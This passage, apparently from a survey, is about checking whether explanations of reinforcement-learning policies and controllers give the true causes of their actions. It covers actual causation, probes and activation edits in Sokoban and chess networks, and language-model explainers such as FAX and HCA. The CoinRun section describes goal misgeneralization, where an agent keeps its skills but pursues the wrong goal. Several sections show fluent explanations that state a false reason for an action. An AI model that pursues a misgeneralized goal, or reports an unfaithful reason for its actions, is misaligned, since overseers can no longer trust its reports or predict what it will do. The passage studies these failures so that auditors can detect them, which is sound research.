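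The counterfactual state may also be impossible. STACHE searches all 500 states of the taxi problem, though only 404 can occur. In the bike study, 18% of the states that GANterfactual-RL generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. An operator who reads "the bikes would have gone elsewhere if this station had held 40" learns little when the station has only 30 docks.

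The explanation can also leave out a cause that has a backup, as an example with two obstacles shows.

### Two obstacles, either of which is enough

Suppose a driving policy brakes if the car is moving fast and a truck or a cyclist is less than 25 metres ahead. On one occasion the car was moving fast, and both a truck and a cyclist were within that distance.

| Scene | Truck | Cyclist | Speed | Action |
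|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Fast | Brakes |
| Truck removed | No | Yes | Fast | Brakes |
| Cyclist removed | Yes | No | Fast | Brakes |
| Both removed | No | No | Fast | Continues |
| Speed reduced | Yes | Yes | Slow | Continues |

Under the "but-for" test used in law, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither the truck nor the cyclist passes this test, because the car would have braked for the other one. If each change in the table counts as one step, the nearest state in which the car does not brake is the one with the lower speed. Someone writing an accident report could therefore truthfully state that the car would not have braked at a lower speed, without mentioning the truck or the cyclist.

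Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that counterfactual explanations in general rely on the but-for test and so miss causes of this kind. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a broader definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. In *Causes and Explanations*, they discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest, where either match alone would burn it down. Each match counts as a cause because the fire would depend on it if the other had not been dropped. By the same reasoning, the truck and the cyclist are each a cause of the braking.

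Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified the definition. A factor, or a group of factors, is an actual cause of an action if it meets these conditions:

1. The factor was present and the action happened.
2. With some other variables held at the values they actually had, changing the factor would have changed the action. (If no variables need to be held, this is the but-for test.)
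3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

The truck alone fails the second condition, because the cyclist was there and the definition no longer allows an auditor to suppose otherwise. The truck and cyclist together pass, as does the car's speed. Each obstacle is then part of a cause, which Halpern says is often what people mean by "a cause" in everyday speech. He does not claim to have proved that this definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

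Holding other variables fixed matters more when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose the car's software checks for a truck first and skips the cyclist check once it has found a reason to brake. Removing the truck does not prevent the braking, because the software would then detect the cyclist and brake. But the cyclist check did not actually trigger the brakes. If an auditor holds that fact fixed and removes the truck, the car continues. In this case, the truck is an actual cause by itself, and the cyclist is not a cause.

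The two versions of the software brake in exactly the same scenes, so no search over scenes could distinguish them. To do that, an auditor needs the code or a record of the internal signals. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm finds every actual cause, but it needs the complete causal model. Their tests show it is practical for models of up to 15 variables, while even the small network for the Brussels house has 512 internal units.

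A complete list of causes may still be a poor explanation for a particular reader. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) repeats a well-known example in which a man's years of work in asbestos manufacturing do not explain his lung cancer to someone who already knows about that work. Similarly, an investigator who saw the truck on video may need the log to mention the cyclist.

### A causal graph of the game

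In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) generate explanations from a causal graph. They tested the explanations with an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. People specify which variables affect which others, for example that supply depots help the agent destroy enemy units and buildings. During the agent's training, a regression model learns the size of each effect.

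To answer "why not build barracks?", the system compares the current situation with the best one under its causal model, then follows the model's graph to the agent's goals. In one example, there was one supply depot and the best number under the model was three. The system explained that the agent built a depot because having more of them was desirable for destroying enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 participants equally among four kinds of explanation. After watching clips of the game, the participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

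| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (*p* = 0.006) or the list of variables (*p* = 0.034), but those given the detailed version did not. Participants without an explanation scored little better than 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. Participants also found the simpler causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but trust did not differ significantly.

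However, the causal graph is a human-drawn description of the game. If another agent built a supply depot every 30 seconds whatever happened, the graph would produce much the same explanation, since depots would still help to win battles. That explanation could satisfy readers and teach them something true about the game, even though the goal it mentions played no part in the agent's choice.

Madumal and colleagues compared their causal models' predictions with what agents do. The models predicted the StarCraft agent's next action up to 94.7% of the time, but a simulated walking robot's only about 57% of the time. As with a decision tree that imitates a policy, accurate prediction does not show that the policy uses the same variables as the model. The paper lists the need to specify the causal model beforehand as a weakness.

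### Causes inside a planner

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) build the causal model from the decision process itself. They mainly study planners that solve a Markov decision process (MDP), an explicit model of the possible states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state. Their causal model includes the equations that turn these into a policy, so they can test whether a reward or a probability caused an action, as well as whether a feature of the current state did.

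They use the earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, together with a measure of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + number of other variables that must change before the factor makes a difference)

In the braking example, the car's speed has a responsibility of 1. The truck and the cyclist have 1/2 each, because each makes a difference only when the other is absent.

In one simulation, a robot could travel to several goals and stop for repairs on the way. It turned left at one junction whether the reward for a repair was −1 or 2. When the reward was −1, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of the turn. When it was 2, only one of them was a cause, because under the computed plan the robot would collect the repair reward repeatedly and never reach the other goal. The explanation revealed a badly chosen repair reward, which the turn alone did not show.

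Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so a faster version samples the possible combinations. Every cause it reports meets the definition, but it can miss others that do. The choice of definition also affects the result. In tests on four tasks, lists of the most important inputs differed by roughly 10 to 20% on average between two versions of the definition and a method based on Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP.

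Nashed and colleagues also ran two studies of about 200 people each, using clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In one study, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. They preferred the causal explanations to older ones that used the same type of information. For a move to the right, one older method's explanation was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

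In the other study, some participants imagined being a passenger and others a driver who could take over. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that referred to future states. Both studies measured what people liked or found helpful, so the evidence that the explanations are faithful comes from the causal model, which contains the planner's own equations.

That evidence is weaker for a neural policy. Nashed and colleagues can still change the network's inputs and observe its actions, but they have no written rewards or probabilities to edit, so the repair reward that explained the robot's route would not appear among the causes they identify.

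## Checking explanations against a policy's internal computation

Researchers can read and overwrite a neural policy's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it computes an action, even though the policy has no written rewards to edit. If they can find where a network stores the robot's destination, for example, they can change it to test whether "heading for the charger" was why the robot turned left.

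### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually begin with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the activations. It computes a score for each possible answer *k* and picks the highest:

score of *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the earlier example of a house with cold nights, a probe for cold weather could be right most of the time by reading a unit that tracks only the hour, even if that unit had no effect on the heater. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places this kind of decoding at association, the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, below intervention and counterfactuals.

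To reach the second rung, researchers change the activations while the network runs, for example by adding the probe's own weights:

new activations = *g* + *w*ₖ

If the network uses what the probe reads, pushing the activations towards "left" should make the agent go left.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an RL agent that had no explicit model of how the game works. The agent might have played well by planning ahead or by using a large set of learned rules of thumb.

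They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but it did far better than a probe that used the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed the future moves. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving.

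For the intervention, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

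| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, so a success rate of 56% is weaker evidence than it seems. Also, the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Still, the probe's edits worked much more often than the random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the plan influences the moves.

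### Good predictions, weak effects

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They used a similar network with 1.29 million parameters and tried to change individual moves on difficult levels from a standard collection.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
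|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |

Edits to a box's direction often failed when the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but only to 20.7% for the agent's direction. If an auditor logged the "next box" reading as the reason for a move, the entry would often predict the agent's play, but changing that reading would rarely change the move.

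Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a likely reason for these weak effects. The network has 96 channels, each a map of the board, and many of them represent movement in a single direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. The earlier probes had given weight to these channels, but also to others only correlated with them.

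The researchers could change the action in 86.3% of cases by directly editing the box movement channels and in 53.2% by editing the agent movement channels. This was slightly better than the probes for boxes and much better for the agent. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing four channels that collect the next action just before the output. Those channels are less useful to an auditor because editing them is almost the same as editing the command, and they contain little information about why the agent is making the move.

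The researchers also traced how the network builds its plan. Its weights extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall produces negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers changed the negative values near a wall to positive ones in one level, the planned route ran through the wall. They found the same kinds of channels and route-extending weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

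### What an observer would have got wrong

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the circling gives the network more time to compute before it makes a push it cannot undo. The plan's accuracy improved by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 points per step at comparable times outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Someone who saw only the moves might call the circling a flaw left over from training.

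In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's movement channels do not represent a route's length. The network favours the route that connects box and target first, which is usually the shorter one because the network extends routes only a few squares at a time. The explanation "it chose the shorter route" would therefore usually match the agent's action without giving its cause.

They tested this by starting the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 moves long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter one. The explanation "it chose the shorter route" would therefore predict ordinary play well but give the wrong cause.

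### The coin at the end of the level

An earlier experiment showed that an explanation can fit every move in training and still be false. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "it goes for the coin" fitted everything the agent did. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

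The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The explanation "it moves right" fitted both tests. A log based on the critic would have given the wrong reason for the actor's moves, namely that the agent was going for the end wall.

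Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it also helps to concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

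Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent can collect a coin without aiming for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the standard agent kept moving right, past coins that were not in its way.

Reading a policy's rules can show that it has not learned the general task before it is tested in new conditions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. Its rules worked on that grid but did not capture the general task of reaching the goal. The agent got stuck when the goal and obstacles were moved, which confirmed this.

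### Training an agent to use its own messages

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), from DeepMind, instead trains an agent to produce messages that report its beliefs and can then steer its actions.

The agent moves around a simulated building with four rooms, each containing a duck with a made-up tag, such as "dax". It earns a reward for collecting the duck with the requested tag. The tags usually stay in the same rooms from one trial to the next, so the agent does best if it remembers where they are. At each step, a decoder turns the agent's memory into either a list of the room for every tag or a sentence giving the location of the requested one. The researchers train the decoder on the correct locations.

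With an ordinary decoder, the message cannot affect the action because it does not go back into the agent. Feeding it back as an input barely helps, probably because the agent has the same information in its memory and can ignore the message. Causal self-talk takes that memory away during training:

1. The agent writes a message based on its current memory.
2. The training procedure resets the memory to its state at the start of the episode but keeps the message.
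3. The agent learns to use the message to make up for what it has lost.

The researchers tried three versions of the last step. In the first, the agent learns to earn as much reward as possible after the reset. In the second, it learns to act as it would have with its memory intact, and in the third, it learns to reconstruct that memory.

To test the result, they inserted a message that gave a random room as the requested duck's location and recorded whether the agent went there next. When messages gave a room for every tag, the agent followed the inserted message much more often with all three versions than with the ordinary decoders. The effect was weaker when the messages were sentences. The reward version still worked best, but the memory version either disrupted learning or had little effect.

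When nobody changed the messages, those from the ordinary decoders matched the agent's next room about as well as those from causal self-talk. A consistency check would therefore not have distinguished the two kinds of message.

The agents all earned similarly high rewards, so the method did not noticeably harm performance on this task. But the reward version requires extra training in which the agent acts with its memory reset, and every version requires correct answers to train the messages. The message must also contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour, which, according to the paper, is unrealistic in more complex environments.

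Another limitation for auditors is that the researchers had to reset the memory for an inserted message to work properly. In normal use, information can reach the action through the memory as well, so the experiment does not show that the message meets the mediator condition. The messages also describe only where the ducks are, not the agent's goals or plans.

### Activations that never occur naturally

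Editing activations can create combinations that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network whose natural states fill a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. An intervention that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

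They found such shifts with three common types of intervention. Some shifts are harmless because they do not change what the later layers compute. Others activate pathways that play no part in normal operation. The worst case for an auditor is when one of these pathways produces the expected action, because the test then appears to confirm a cause that the network does not normally use.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with extra training that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, but do not present this as a final solution. The problem also arose in the Sokoban research, where Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that strong edits could make the agent act randomly. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the importance of channels by erasing only their stored values and recomputing them from the previous observation, which kept the activations closer to those seen in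 training. Erasing the 59 channels they had linked to routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

An intervention can also change an agent's behavior without revealing all the causes of that behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Editing one channel that tracks the cheese directed the agent towards a chosen square with an average path probability of 0.647. Editing all 11 such channels raised this to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

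### A plan that does not decide the move

A network can also compute a plan and then act on something else. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested the network Leela by activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another run. Leela's choice of move depended unusually strongly on activations for the destination square of the third move in the best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found similar evidence for the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit.

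However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences the network learned in training can override this look-ahead. A log that quoted the planned line would then accurately describe a computation inside the network, but not the reason for its move.

### Larger policies

Even the Sokoban network is only partly understood. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of its 96 channels or explain how it switches between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changed the network's plan for no apparent reason. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls robots, has about 7 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the Sokoban network.

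Research on the internal computation of such models is recent. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the work introducing well-known robot systems such as RT-1 and ALOHA did not analyse their internal representations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) introduced what they call the first framework for interpreting and steering VLAs through their internal representations. They changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a physical robot arm, without retraining either model.

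*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports finding only a handful of studies that had looked inside VLAs by October 2026. It uses activation patching on the part of the model that generates movements to measure where the instruction affects those movements. It also checks a faster, approximate form of patching against the full method, because the approximation is more reliable for some models than for others.

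Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name each feature after the situations in which it is active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the usual test of a name, which is to hold the feature at a high value and see whether the output changes in the way the name implies.

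In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), changing a single feature altered a robot's motion, sometimes in ways that did not show up in the task's success rate. But the study concludes that these interventions "cannot cleanly isolate causal variables". An engineer could use them to show that a feature affects the robot's motion, but would need more evidence to establish that the feature's name describes the reason for a particular movement.

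## Language models that explain a controller's decisions afterwards

Operators are more likely to receive a sentence such as "heating early because a cold evening is coming" than to see a network's activations. In many recent systems, a language model writes that sentence after the controller has acted. The language model had no part in the decision, so it can name the right cause only by finding it in the material it received, discovering it by running the controller, or guessing correctly.

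### From the log to the sentence

Such a system usually works in four steps:

1. A user asks a question, such as "why did the pump speed up at noon?"
2. The system chooses a tool, such as SHAP or a simulator, and runs it.
3. Software converts the tool's output into text or structured data.
4. A language model writes an answer from this data and a description of the plant.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains predictions about energy systems by giving a language model a structured summary instead of the SHAP and LIME plots. The summary includes the prediction, whether each feature raised or lowered it, and scores for the explanation's fidelity and stability.

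*TalkToAgent* applies the same idea to an RL policy that sets the voltages of two pumps in a system of four water tanks. It uses a language model in five roles: one to choose the tool, one to write the explanation, and three to write, check and repair any code the tools need. With GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right tool with 96.7% accuracy, but the researchers judged the written explanations only qualitatively.

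A false reason can enter at any step. If a user asks how a more "conservative" controller would have behaved, *TalkToAgent* has a language model turn the word into a number that smooths the recorded pump settings, so the answer depends on the number the model chooses. The tool itself may be inaccurate. The language model that writes the explanation may also add something that no tool produced, especially if it is instructed to relate the results to the plant, as it is in *TalkToAgent*.

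In the earlier heater example, SHAP split the credit for heating now equally between the room temperature and the forecast. A language model might turn these scores into "the controller heated early because a cold hour was coming and power was still cheap". The scores support the first reason. The second reason, which was false in that example, comes from general knowledge of how predictive controllers behave. A reader can't tell from the sentence which reason is based on the scores.

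### Three policies in one game

Kim and colleagues measured how well explanations of this kind match the policy they describe. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three policies with different rewards: Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two policies can choose the same action in the same state for different reasons, so knowing the game is not enough to explain their choices.

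The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question. Ten questions are about why the policy did something, 11 about what it would do if the state were different, 10 about when it would take some action, such as sleeping, and 10 about its plans.

To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each specifies a change to the game state and the action the policy should then take. Software makes each change and runs the policy, and the score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actual actions.

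FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI), Kim and colleagues' claim-checking system, drafts an explanation using several tools, including SHAP, then checks each doubtful claim with up to three tool calls. These checks can use only two tools, both of which run the policy itself. One edits the state, and the other searches for a similar state in which the action changes.

Suppose the draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim.

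| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sequence of planning, tools and draft | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sequence, then general self-reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Fixed sequence, then claim checks (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Dashboard of tool outputs, no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |

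Access to tools made little difference unless the system used them to check specific claims. The score rose most on "why" questions, from 0.13 for the fixed sequence to 0.54 for FAX.

The self-reflection version rules out the possibility that FAX scores higher only because it rewrites its draft. Kim and colleagues took the drafts from the FAX runs and asked the language model which parts to keep, revise or remove, without letting it run the policy, so it had no new information about the policy. They scored all the versions together. The unrevised drafts and the reflected versions both scored 0.18, while FAX scored 0.40 and did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

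### How to read a score of 0.46

A score of 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions derived from the explanations came true. As Kim and colleagues point out, it does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. A true statement can lead to a false prediction if the evaluating model reasons badly. When a smaller model did the evaluation, FAX's score fell to 0.28 and the plain language model's to 0.06, though FAX still scored highest.

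Crafter has 17 possible actions, so random guesses would be right about 6% of the time. FAX does far better, but a reader who relied on its explanations in the same way would still be wrong more than half the time.

The score also depends on the content of the explanation. A cautious description of one simple habit may be easier to confirm than a description of a whole strategy. FAX may have a further advantage because it can report the result of an edit it has already tried, and the evaluator may then propose the same edit. Kim and colleagues gave such repeats less weight in separate tests on tabular data, but the scoring they describe for Crafter does not. They acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a system that runs the policy equally often without targeting particular claims. Some of the gain might therefore come from having more facts about the policy, whether or not those facts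 test the draft.

The tabular tests show that a language model can score well on explanations by relying on general knowledge. They used classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending, and random explanations would score about 0.5. The plain language model scored 0.74 without running the classifiers, above FAX's 0.70, because the classifiers had mostly learned what anyone would expect, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the plain model fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text. An investigator often needs an explanation because a controller has done something unexpected, and general knowledge is least reliable in those cases.

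FAX can also reject a true reason if another cause would have produced the same action. For the earlier car that braked behind both a truck and a cyclist, it could reject "braking for the truck" because the car would have braked for the cyclist anyway. The checks also require more computation. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 14,900 for the same sequence without them.

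### Explaining a predictive controller

A language model can explain an MPC decision using the optimization problem itself. In Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), Naagarajan and colleagues collect three kinds of evidence before the language model writes anything.

The first is the solver's multipliers, which suggest which limit to test. The second is a knowledge graph, a map of physical effects whose arrows are marked positive or negative. In the greenhouse, for example, sunshine raises the temperature (positive) and ventilation lowers it (negative). HCA can follow the arrows back from a limit to whatever could cause a breach.

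The third is a time-lag analysis. An algorithm called PCMCI searches three months of data for earlier events linked to the controller's actions, looking back up to 12 hours. Suppose it finds that heating tends to follow low outdoor temperatures by two hours. If the temperature two hours ago was more than two standard deviations from its average, HCA counts this as support for a historical explanation.

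HCA then considers five possible reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first one with enough support:

1. A safety limit required the action.
2. More than 70% of the alternative actions tried were infeasible.
3. Without the action, the system would later break a limit.
4. The action reduced costs by more than 5%.
5. More than half of the action's usual historical causes were present.

For the first reason, HCA solves the problem again without the candidate limit. The third check simulates the system without the action, which can show that heating was useful but not why the controller chose it.

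Naagarajan and colleagues say that this order reflects the structure of MPC decisions. It does not rank the reasons by how much each affected the particular action. In the two-hour heater example, the temperature limit would pass the first check and become the main reason. HCA would then not consider costs, although a building manager might care most about those.

GPT-4o turns the result into prose. In one example, the greenhouse heating comes on at 05:30 on a cold morning. The LIME-based explanation cites only the low indoor and outdoor temperatures. The HCA-based explanation adds that the forecast is 5 °C outdoors with no sunshine, and that without heating the greenhouse would cool to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C.

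The second explanation is much more useful, but it wrongly gives 18 °C as the hard limit. The hard limit is 14 °C, and 18 °C is only the bottom of the greenhouse's comfort range. An operator deciding whether to switch off the heating would mistake a preference for a safety limit.

### What HCA's scores measure

Naagarajan and colleagues' main measure is answer correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

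| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA with shared settings | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| HCA after calibration | none reported | 0.894 | 0.880 |

HCA beats LIME on all three systems. The paper describes calibration as raising the score from 0.478 to about 0.88, but the first number comes from the greenhouse and the second from the other two systems. Calibration adjusts how large a multiplier must be before HCA treats a limit as active. The greenhouse's comfort limits have no multipliers, so calibration does not apply to them.

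Software scores answer correctness by comparing the meaning and facts of each explanation with a reference text based on human annotations. A high score therefore shows that HCA agrees with the annotators, even if they misjudged why the controller acted. An MPC problem can be solved again in a fraction of a second, so the researchers could have tested the explanations more directly by removing each stated cause and reporting how often the action changed.

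The "faithfulness" score used by Naagarajan and colleagues is weak evidence of whether an explanation gives the true cause. It is the share of an explanation's statements that the current readings or multipliers support, so it rewards repeating the supplied context. Methods that fill in templates scored about 1.0, while HCA scored 0.312 on the greenhouse. Naagarajan and colleagues reply that a true statement about a forecast earns no credit under this measure. That is a fair defence, but HCA scored 0.000 on the building, where multipliers were available and would have counted as support.

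Seven experts also rated explanations, giving them an average of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy. Their agreement on accuracy was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In direct comparisons, they preferred HCA to LIME for identifying the root cause 68% of the time. This is evidence that experts find HCA's explanations more plausible than LIME's, but they did not rerun the controller to check the reasons.

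Naagarajan and colleagues gave the same evidence to a fixed template and four language-model setups, then compared the top-ranked cause from each with experts' annotations for 67 greenhouse scenarios. Precision was 0.71 for the template and between 0.79 and 0.90 for the language models. The researchers conclude that the models affect fluency but not the causal reasoning, and a second ranking measure, on which the template scored highest, partly supports this. But the precision scores suggest that a language model can also change which cause comes first. It could agree with experts more often simply because it has learned what they usually expect.

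Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that HCA scores 0.61 without the time-lag analysis, 28% below the full system, which implies a full score of about 0.85. In the main greenhouse results, however, the full system scores 0.478, and removing the time-lag analysis lowers it to 0.324. The paper also gives 0.812 for the building with an expert-made knowledge graph, which matches neither 0.394 nor 0.894. It reports that only 12.1% of evaluations scored below 0.5, which would put the overall average at 0.44 or higher, yet the building and the chemical plant both average less than that before calibration. These numbers may come from different versions of HCA, and its ranking above LIME is better supported than any single score.

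The paper's analysis of failures matters more to an auditor. HCA sometimes attributes a preventive action to present conditions. Naagarajan and colleagues report misattribution rates of up to 45% for the greenhouse, 30% for the chemical plant and 15% for the building. For example, HCA may attribute heating before sunrise to the current lack of sunlight when the cause was a forecast that the greenhouse would get too cold hours later. They call these errors of emphasis because the statements about physics remain correct. But an explanation that emphasizes the wrong cause fails at its main purpose, and HCA was designed to explain forecast-driven actions.

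### Scoring text about learned policies

Studies of RL policies also differ in what they compare the explanations with. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, had seven language models explain the actions of agents that balance a pole on a cart or land a spacecraft. For 15 states per task, the models received the state, the action and a feature score for each input. Human evaluators rated the explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness and fidelity. Soundness means that an explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's goal. Fidelity means that it mentions the inputs with the highest feature scores.

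On the landing task, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness and 1.02 for fidelity, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored a perfect 2.00 on both. But a perfect fidelity score shows only that the text matches the feature scores, so if the feature scores misrepresent the policy, the text will too.

The soundness measure can give a true explanation a score of zero. Belouadah and colleagues give zero to "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" because it contradicts the agent's goal of landing there. But a badly trained agent might do that, just as the CoinRun agents ran past the coin. An unsound explanation also receives zero for fidelity, so an accurate explanation of a misguided policy would score zero on both measures.

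In Belouadah and colleagues' study, repeated criticism and revision by the same model raised GPT-4o's soundness on the landing task from 1.05 to 1.84. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that self-reflection does not help, but the tasks differ. Belouadah and colleagues' models already had the feature scores and a description of the physics, so they could catch a missing feature or a confusion of left and right when they reviewed their drafts. In Crafter, the drafts lacked facts about the policy that the model could not recover by rereading them.

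Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, give the language model a much smaller role, using it only to translate the user's question into a database query. A separate program then groups similar logged states and finds the conditions that usually accompany each action, and a template puts these conditions into words. The researchers also tried three language models in place of the template, but the models left out some of the information and presented the observations badly.

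Researchers tested the explanations by converting them into rules, comparing the rules with the policy's logged actions, and then letting the rules control the system. In one test, the original policy adjusted the tilt of mobile-phone antennas.

| Controller | Agreement with logged actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | 11.08 |
| Rules with six levels per input | 80% | 10.10 |
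| Rules with two levels per input | 70% | 10.88 |

The rules that less often matched the policy earned a reward closer to the policy's, so good performance is weak evidence that an explanation describes the original policy. Terra and colleagues also measured agreement on the same data they used to derive the rules, which limits what the agreement figures can show. As with a copied decision tree, the conditions in the rules may accompany an action without causing it.

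Explanations of a whole policy are harder to check. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system that summarizes an agent's strategy, goals and typical failures from records of its behaviour. The summaries resemble experts' analyses, and users strongly prefer them to demonstrations. Admoni warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as the text becomes more abstract and fluent. For example, almost any action is compatible with "it manages the cold cautiously", whereas one unheated night with a forecast below 5 °C would disprove "it heats whenever the forecast is below 5 °C".

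### Rephrasing and testing

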